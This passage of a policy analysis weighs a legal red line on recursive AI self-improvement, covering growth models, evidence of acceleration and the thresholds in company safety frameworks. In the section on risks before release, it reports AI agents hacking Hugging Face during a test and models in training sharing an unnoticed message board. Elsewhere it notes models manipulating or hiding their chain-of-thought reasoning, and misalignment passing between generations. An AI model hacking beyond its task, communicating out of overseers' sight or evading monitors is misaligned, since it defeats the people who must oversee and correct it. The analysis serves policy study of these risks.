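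However, some dangerous abilities have already appeared. Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public in April because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, and people still chose the company's research directions at the time. Pachocki likewise describes current models as becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. Skill at AI research may also be of little help in developing some abilities. Pachocki notes that current training methods improve skills that are easy to measure faster than skills that are not. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

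Supporters can reply that a limit on self-improvement would supplement limits on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it need not come first to be useful. An automated laboratory might also produce an ability that nobody had thought to test for. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. The reply is sound, but it is a better argument for close monitoring than for a ban.

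### Laws and safety tests could fall behind

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law for AI companies, until September 2025. ChatGPT had come out 34 months earlier, in November 2022. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, it grows nearly 30-fold in 34 months, and if it doubles every four months, about 360-fold.

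Critics could object that these figures show a problem with legislatures, which were behind before AI did much AI research. Governments could respond by making rules faster or by giving an agency the power to update them. Anthropic also expects that, even if AI research became fully automatic, the effects would reach most people only as fast as elections, clinical trials and construction allow.

But a cyberattack does not require a clinical trial or a new factory. Safety testing is also exposed to the full speed-up, because it happens inside the laboratory. If a developer trained a better model every month, a six-week test would end after the company had moved on to another model. An agreed line would help, since governments could decide in advance what happens when a company reaches it, instead of starting the debate then.

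Transformer used the same dates to criticise Amodei, who is among those giving the warning, for an earlier plan that put transparency first and binding rules later. His position has since changed, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would include testing, auditing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### Flaws could pass from one model to the next

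Nobody has a reliable way to give an AI good values. Pachocki describes two main methods. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, which works well on average but can fail in situations training did not cover. They can also have the model learn from text that shows good behaviour, but if they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its principles to reach them.

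Agents now filter and generate much of the training data for new models, and supply the rewards, so a model with a subtle flaw could pass it on to its successors, whether or not it intended to. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood with each generation, until people lose control.

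The same loop might also remove flaws. AI researchers can work on alignment as well as capabilities. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says that sufficiently well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed or, if they found none, be wise enough to stop development.

Both sides can agree that each generation of AI inherits flaws from the last and still disagree about whether those flaws grow. As an invented example, suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000. If that rate triples with each generation, it reaches about 7% after six generations. If it halves each time, it falls to one task in 640,000.

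People would have to measure the rate to find out, and their tools for this are getting worse. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing any reasoning down. One better-aligned model is encouraging, but it isn't enough to show which way the rate will go over many generations, especially if each is harder to check than the one before. This is the best argument for the Beijing scientists' demand that people assist in the work as well as approve it.

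### Whoever automates first could gain a decisive lead

A company that automates its research can put thousands of AI systems to work on building better ones. If that widens its lead, it can use the better models to widen the lead again. At some point the company, or the state that controls it, might be too far ahead in technology for anyone to restrain. It would also need fewer employees, so fewer people could hold it back by refusing to take part in something they think is wrong. Pachocki warns of "extreme concentration of power" in a world where a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

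This is also a strong reason to get there first, because if the winner can dominate everyone else, no government wants a rival to win. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first and partly because a pause would delay AI's benefits. Supporters of a red line reply that the reason to race disappears if everyone stops together and can check that the others have stopped. They are right, but their argument then depends on verification. Anthropic warns that whoever secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

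A red line could also protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect, which is roughly Palihapitiya's complaint. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, suggested a different rule in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The developer with the best model could not use it for frontier research, but everyone else would have access to it. A competitor could still use that model to build a better one, and another competitor could then use the new one, so Howard is wrong to argue that the rule "by definition" stops the frontier from advancing. The rule would do more to keep any one company from pulling far ahead, which is the problem here. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather make it widely available.

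### The danger begins before release

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the typical respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The company had not yet announced the model at the time, so a law that applied only at release would have had no effect on its use in research.

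The Hugging Face attack also came from inside a developer. OpenAI's models carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, models in training at OpenAI had for months shared what amounted to a message board, which OpenAI noticed only after the attack. Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents and paused some of its training in the aftermath, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

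One could accept all this and still see no need for a special red line on self-improvement. A government could require safety tests before any internal use of a new model, whether for AI research or accounting. That rule would cover both a model that was dangerous because it could hack and one that could build its successor.

Unlike most other uses of AI, AI research can make a company money without the model ever being released. A company earns money from a model that is good at customer service by letting customers use it, so it will want to release the model at some point. It can keep a model that is good at AI research to itself and still profit. A rule that begins at release might therefore never apply to the most important systems. Anthropic's waiting period avoids this problem because the 14 days begin when training ends. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* likewise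 asks for strong security inside the company if rapid autonomous improvement becomes possible, to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing critical software. The chance that a model is never released is a strong reason for a rule to apply before release, but it leaves open what the rule should require.

### Rivals might find a clear line easier to agree on

Countries that distrust each other often find it easier to ban something entirely than to agree on how much of it to allow. The smallest nuclear weapons were about as powerful as the largest conventional bombs, but governments still treat any use of a nuclear weapon as a different kind of act. If they had tried to agree on an acceptable size of explosion, they would probably never have settled on a limit. A ban on AI that builds its successor without people might be easier to agree on for the same reason, whereas a limit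 on how much AI may contribute to research would give each side an opening to ask for a little more.

But AI research has no boundary as obvious as the one around nuclear weapons. Amodei, quoted by Häggström, calls self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities", and Fortune reports that companies already use the term for different parts of it. Rivals would also find it harder to detect a violation because, as Anthropic notes, a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

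Amodei proposes basing the line on time. It is hard to say how autonomous a research system is, but an inspector with access could check whether a company used a new model for capability research in the first 60 days. This makes the rule clearer, but it brings back haggling over where to set the limit, as the gap between his 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14 shows. A clear line would be valuable, but that is a weak reason to think self-improvement provides one. The American think tank IFP is more cautious and recommends that the United States and China develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities while they prepare ways to verify them.

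### Which arguments need progress to accelerate sharply?

The argument about power depends on the ability to build better AI more than the other arguments do. If one company is six months ahead and everyone moves at the same steady speed, it will still be six months ahead a year later. But if automation lets it work four times as fast while its rivals stay at the old speed, it will be three and a half years ahead after a year, measured at the old pace.

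The claim that self-improvement opens the way to other dangers depends less on speed. If new abilities arrive gradually, regulators can test for hacking or weapons design as each one approaches, but if they arrive together within a few months, a limit on the process that produces them is much more useful. The worry about falling behind is justified for legislatures at the current pace, but safety tests take weeks or months, so they would fall behind only if progress became much faster.

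Flaws could pass between models whether progress is fast or slow. Slower progress would give people more time to notice them, but it would not help much if each generation were harder to understand. Internal use would also be a problem without acceleration, because developers already use new models before the public sees them. A clear line would still have appeal if progress were slow, although governments might feel less need for one.

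Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence, To Vima reports. If he is right, the argument about power is much weaker, but a developer could still lose control of its agents during a test, as OpenAI did.

The evaluation organisation METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. At double speed, a company with a six-month lead would be 18 months ahead within a year if its rivals had no such help. But OpenAI is automating its research too, so Anthropic's lead would grow by less, if at all.

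## Would AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

New technology has always helped people invent more technology, but this does not always speed up progress. Better computers help engineers design better chips, yet the semiconductor industry needs more and more researchers to keep up its pace, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. AI research could be different, since better AI might supply the extra researchers as well as better tools. Economists have a simple model for working out whether this extra help would outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

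### The growth model

The model tracks a software level, A, which measures how much a developer gets out of its compute. When A doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half as much. How fast A grows depends on how much research goes on and how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = k × A^(−β) × R^λ

Here R is research effort, and λ (lambda) measures the returns to it. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate from the same effort halves each time A doubles. The constant k sets the overall pace.

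As long as people do the research, R rises only when developers hire more researchers. If AI does all of it, and software twice as good supplies twice the effort, R grows in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes k × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling lasts six months. Each doubling then takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ = 1.2, and about 1.23 times as long if λ = 0.7.

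| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 6 months | 13.8 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| All ten (a 1,024-fold improvement) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

With λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 46 months in total, so the equation predicts infinitely good software by then. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then, but software could improve enormously first. With λ = 0.7, progress slows down but never stops.

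These futures look alike at first. If six-month doublings were about to turn into an explosion, the second doubling would arrive only about three weeks early. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. A research system can pass the point where improvements amplify each other before any speed-up is visible, and it can also advance quickly without passing that point because its researchers are productive.

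### What the model leaves out

λ and β may change as research goes on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how this could reduce an explosion to a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would fall only by half. Some improvements also have a low ceiling: code that already runs at 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. To keep accelerating, AI would have to solve each new bottleneck as it appeared, including in work such as designing new architectures, where it is expensive to check whether an idea is any good.

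The model also treats all abilities as one, although AI may be much better at AI research than at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to research skills is more likely in the near term than one that reaches the wider economy.

The model leaves out money, so it underestimates the potential for acceleration. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which help make AI better still. This loop is slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build, but the effects of the two loops add together. A software loop that would slow down on its own could accelerate with enough investment.

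### Can clever research replace experiments?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model. Research therefore requires both thinking and testing, and automation multiplies only the thinking.

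A clever enough researcher can skip some experiments by choosing more informative ones, learning more from small models, or stopping failing runs early. But some questions may need a large run no matter how clever the researcher is, such as whether a technique that works on a small model also works at full size.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed:

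- **Above 1:** more thinking can make up for missing experiments, so research effort keeps growing and the simple model is roughly right.
- **Exactly 1:** more thinking always helps, but by less. If thinking and testing matter equally, twice the thinking gives only 1.41 times the effort. This halves the effective λ, and the explosive case in the table becomes one in which each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last.
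- **Below 1:** effort approaches a ceiling set by the chips. Once it gets there, with β = 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd applied this reasoning to Anthropic in the spring of 2026. If AI made the company's researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because compute would not have grown too. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress less than twice as fast.

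In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to try to measure how far each can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They would like developers to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

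Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This would ease the bottleneck, unless a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the newest model, because then experiments would grow along with the models and cancel the gain. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth, and this may be the most important unknown in the debate.

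### Published estimates

Cunningham and colleagues turn the model into a test that real data could settle. An acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. **The return to research**, which is λ divided by β. Over a period of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1.
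2. **How much research effort rises when AI gets more capable.** There is almost no direct evidence on this.
3. **How much capability rises when software gets more efficient.** The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

Together, the first and third numbers imply that each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. To see whether it does, the paper compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9% per point, so the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Reaching 15% per point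 would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same period.

The true figure may be lower than 9%, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the real gain in labour productivity was about 1.6-fold, which would be only 3% per point. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the paper predicts that the effect will grow as models improve. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

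The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold progress a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold a year for all stages of training. If research effort still triples each year, the slowest estimate gives a return to research of about 0.4 and raises the threshold to about 40% per point. The fastest gives a return of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would already exceed.

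The paper's conclusion is therefore a reasonable best guess, but revising one input could overturn it. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) says it "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which combines chips and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave it 8%.

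### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

New evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

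*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares the loss of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

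Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence against the popular idea that pretraining has plateaued. That seems right, but it is much harder to tell whether AI caused the acceleration. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, contributed to insights about pretraining, but not how much of the improvement those insights explain.

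In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues for a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, when the curve bends, as two years of research coming to fruition. On this account, OpenAI combined a backlog of ordinary human ideas with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. He also notes that the measurement may be faulty because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between some of the models and because the test sample is small.

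If the speed-up comes from catching up on a backlog, the curve should eventually flatten again, whereas a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI would make it steeper with each generation. There is less than a year of data since the curve bent, which is not enough to tell the two apart.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time, but pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks for reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two capability indexes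 show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this, METR researchers hypothesise that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs.

At Anthropic, by contrast, METR finds that capabilities have grown nearly twice as fast as before. But OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that large-scale training in reasoning caused both speed-ups, and that it began later at Anthropic. Epoch AI likewise found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. If nostalgebraist is right, each company's pace roughly doubled once, which does not show that progress will keep speeding up.

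### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI were already transforming research, some of the effect should be publicly visible. METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* examines whether the pace of three kinds of discovery has changed.

The change is clearest in software security. People reported six vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 by early August 2026. For Firefox, the total rose from 210 to 342. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, so some of the additional flaws are probably less important.

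METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July. But AI had helped solve only three of the open problems on the established lists that METR checked. The evidence has since grown stronger. Huxiu reports that in November an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field.

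The third kind of discovery, making algorithms more efficient, is the closest to AI research. METR found no clear acceleration in this area. It tracked seven long-running efforts, including a chess engine, a data compression prize and a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the language-model contest, only five contributions came from AI, and they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record by 23%, which was not an unusually large step.

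This counts against the view that explosive self-improvement has already begun, but not decisively. Companies have good reasons to keep improvements to their training methods secret, and some restrict how much their public models can help with frontier AI development. People have also spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws, and perhaps much less on these contests. METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle".

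### Why it might slow down

Sceptics can accept that AI can do research. Their best argument is that progress also requires things other than intelligence, and that these will not speed up to match.

One of these is time, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. In the explosive case in the table, the sixth doubling takes only three months, so software would soon have to improve faster than developers could train new flagship models. But more efficient software also shortens the runs, and not every advance needs a new run from scratch. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's base models into superhuman AI researchers.

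Progress may also need more chips for reasons other than running experiments. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times at small ones. Better algorithms may therefore help only on bigger computers, in which case progress would stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. That growth is not guaranteed, since local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

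Data could also limit the speedup. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. If large models are similar, an AI that invents better training methods is working on the smaller source of progress. However, AI agents already filter and generate training data, so they can work on the larger source too.

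Physical limits are the most certain obstacle to continued acceleration but the least useful for predicting when it would end, because nobody knows how far away most of them are. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so a language model's loss can never reach zero, and no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity. Such limits can still leave room for large gains. In the contest to train a small language model, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

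The sceptics make a good case against endless acceleration, but a weaker one against acceleration that lasts a few years. If it stopped after ten doublings in efficiency, software would still be about a thousand times as efficient as before.

### What each outcome would mean for a red line

If progress levelled off before AI could do research without people, a red line at that ability would do little good or harm, because nobody would reach it. If progress levelled off later, some worries that do not depend on speed would remain, such as AI systems passing flaws to their successors. But those worries are a clearer reason to oversee the laboratories than to set a special limit on self-improvement.

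A steady speed-up would make a red line more useful but not urgent. If AI doubled the pace of progress and the pace then held steady, regulators would have half as long to study each generation, but they could still learn from one before the next arrived. Governments could start with testing and reporting requirements and tighten them as evidence came in. A fixed ban would be harder to justify, since waiting for better evidence would do relatively little harm.

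In a sharp take-off with λ = 1.2, the first five doublings take 23 months, the next five take 12 and the five after that take six. A government that started writing a rule only once the acceleration was obvious would probably finish too late. Governments would need to set the red line in advance, with an early warning threshold well before AI can run the whole research cycle.

The evidence in late 2026 fits a faster pace better than a plateau, but it doesn't show whether the speed-up is a single jump or the start of a take-off. A government therefore has to decide whether to prepare a red line before it knows which is happening. Preparing one makes sense even if a take-off is fairly unlikely, because the first few doublings would give so little warning. Enforcing a ban now would require more confidence that a take-off is coming than these estimates support.

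## Where exactly could the line be drawn?

A government that wants a red line ready before any take-off needs wording that companies and inspectors will apply in the same way. Current definitions are of four kinds, based on what the AI can do, how fast progress is, how much people are still involved, or how the company has set up the system. A company can be well past the line under one definition and far from it under another.

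A good threshold should pass four tests. Companies should reach it while there is still time to act, and outsiders should be able to tell when they have. Companies should not be able to evade it by renaming a job or splitting up a project. Ordinary tools should not already meet it, because nobody would enforce a prohibition that every developer was violating when it took effect.

### What the AI can do

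OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each compare AI with their own research staff. One way to reach the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, is with models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", even at up to five times the cost of the people. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for AI that can, at roughly the same cost as the people, "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI. "Any team" could mean every team or just one, and a company might be able to automate one team years before it could automate them all.

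OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can carry out AI research without people, and one sign of this is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling such an agent from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. This objection is fair, because a model that proves theorems no person could prove, but cannot tell which experiment is worth running, might or might not qualify.

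A line drawn where AI can fully replace research staff comes too late. Suppose AI did 90% of a company's research almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. If compute allowed, research would run ten times as fast, yet the AI still could not replace the staff. In May, METR's reviewers similarly wrote that Anthropic's case for low risk overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation (METR, 2026). A company could also stay below the line by keeping one necessary task for people.

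On a plain reading, agents that write most of a company's research code already meet OpenAI's High level, so that level could work as an early warning threshold but not as a red line.

### How fast progress runs

Anthropic's other route to the threshold is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
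2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. A year at double the rate would therefore be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. If compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

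OpenAI's threshold is higher. Its second sign of a Critical model is a jump between generations, such as the one from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. This pace would have to last several months. Google DeepMind gives no number and requires only "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the size of the speed-up required. If progress gets 50% faster every year, it is never twice as fast as the year before, but it is more than twice as fast as in a fixed starting year within two years, and over seven times as fast after five. OpenAI fixes its baseline in 2024 and Anthropic excludes periods in which AI contributed significantly, so neither can move the baseline up each year. Google DeepMind can, because its baseline is "historical rates".

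The main weakness of speed definitions is that the evidence arrives late. Google DeepMind's wording requires that a model "has been used" to accelerate development, so a newly trained model cannot meet it, however capable it is. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward, and added a week later that this had already happened (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

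Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" is meant to deal with this delay. Zinner reports that on 10 November the company announced it had met the threshold, based on its general pace and the models it expects to build, not on how its current models perform. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's direction and the second is about one model. But outsiders can't easily check a threshold that depends on forecasts. According to Zinner, forecasts for future models were among the material that Anthropic did not let METR publish.

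### The company thresholds side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of wording | April 2025 | July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Ability | High: a mid-career engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research scientist | Could replace all research scientists and engineers | Could automate the work of "any team" improving AI |
| Speed | Critical: five times as fast, for several months | Twice as fast, mainly or partly because of automation | "Substantially" faster |
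| Baseline for speed | 2024 | Expected and fastest extended rates without significant AI help | "Historical rates", undated |
| Main changes since the start of 2025 | New levels in April 2025 | Split in two in 2025, rewritten in February 2026, revised in April and July | Grouped with misalignment in April 2026 |

OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Google DeepMind used to treat AI research and misalignment as separate risks but merged them in April, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It also added a lower level for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that the company cannot rule out that they could undermine human control. That level would apply even to a model that was poor at AI research.

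Anthropic has revised its wording most often. In March 2025, according to its version history, it split its threshold into a lower one, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and a higher one, dramatic acceleration. The current policy no longer has the lower threshold, although Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible. In February 2026, Anthropic described dramatic acceleration as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

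The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would run at half its old pace, and AI brings it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace people could manage alone, but nobody outside would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue. That is reasonable if the worry is an explosion, but less so if the worry is that flaws pass from model to model, since the company would depend just as heavily on AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

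The April and July revisions both ruled out interpretations under which the company would have crossed the line sooner. Drafters often notice a problem only when a real case comes close, so the revisions need not have been made in bad faith. But they are a good reason for someone other than the company to control the wording of a binding rule.

### How little people take part

News reports usually define recursive self-improvement as AI improving itself without human involvement. Scribner, in Axios, defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". He also reports an OpenAI employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. A red line based on Scribner's definition would permit this work because people still direct it.

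Some definitions draw the line at self-improvement without human involvement. The Beijing scientists' rule bars self-improvement without "explicit human approval and assistance", and the Rome participants' condition applies to fully automated self-improvement. These definitions do not require anyone to estimate a growth rate. An inspector can ask who approved a training run and look for the record. Ordinary coding tools fall outside these definitions because a programmer who asks for help with a function is taking part.

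Definitions that depend on whether a person remains involved are easy to evade, because a company could leave one decision to a busy manager and truthfully report that it had met the condition. They also permit a great deal of acceleration, because a few people could direct a very fast laboratory without breaking the rule.

### How the system is set up

The remaining group of possible lines concerns an AI's permissions and connections, such as whether it can change the training code, start large training runs and judge the results. A model that can do only one of these cannot complete a cycle of self-improvement by itself. If it can do all three, people may find out about a new model only after it exists.

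The most detailed version comes from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, in an article summarised in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026). It has five levels:

1. **Ordinary help with research:** no extra limits.
2. **Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal:** the system must run in isolation, and the developer must keep logs.
3. **AI that proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure:** limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside tests.
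4. **AI that does most of the development:** a special licence and continuous auditing.
5. **Full recursive self-improvement:** no unsupervised development in principle, and international evaluation of every experiment.

The scheme also includes four "gates". The first restricts a system's authority to modify itself and do original research, and the second restricts its use of key resources. The third separates the stages of development so that no single system can complete the loop, and the fourth requires human approval for every major change.

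Separating the stages is a good idea, but "the same system" needs a definition. If one copy of a model designs a successor and another copy grades it, the two copies may share blind spots. A strict rule against this would also prohibit current practice, since agents at frontier developers already generate training data and supply rewards. A narrower rule could let AI score a new model but leave people to decide whether that model replaces the old one.

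The Institute for Security and Technology is trying to separate recursive self-improvement from routine development. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, with the improved version then making further improvements. An AI that fixes a bug in the training software is therefore doing routine work. If it finds a better training method, and the model trained with that method goes on to look for the next one, the process is recursive. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a late-2026 post by Jackson, discusses how to distinguish the two and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Her focus on configurations brings the institute closer to proposals based on an AI's set-up than to a test of speed.

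The AI newsletter Turing Post draws a similar distinction. Most "self-improving" agents today improve their prompts, tools, memory and code, whereas true recursive self-improvement would change how developers build models, including the data, architecture and training methods. Drawing the line there would exclude many ordinary tools but still cover the leading laboratories, where agents already work on data and training. The institute describes the property as "now emerging in tangible ways". Regulators can use its definition to decide where to look more closely, but a ban based on it would prohibit work that companies already do every day.

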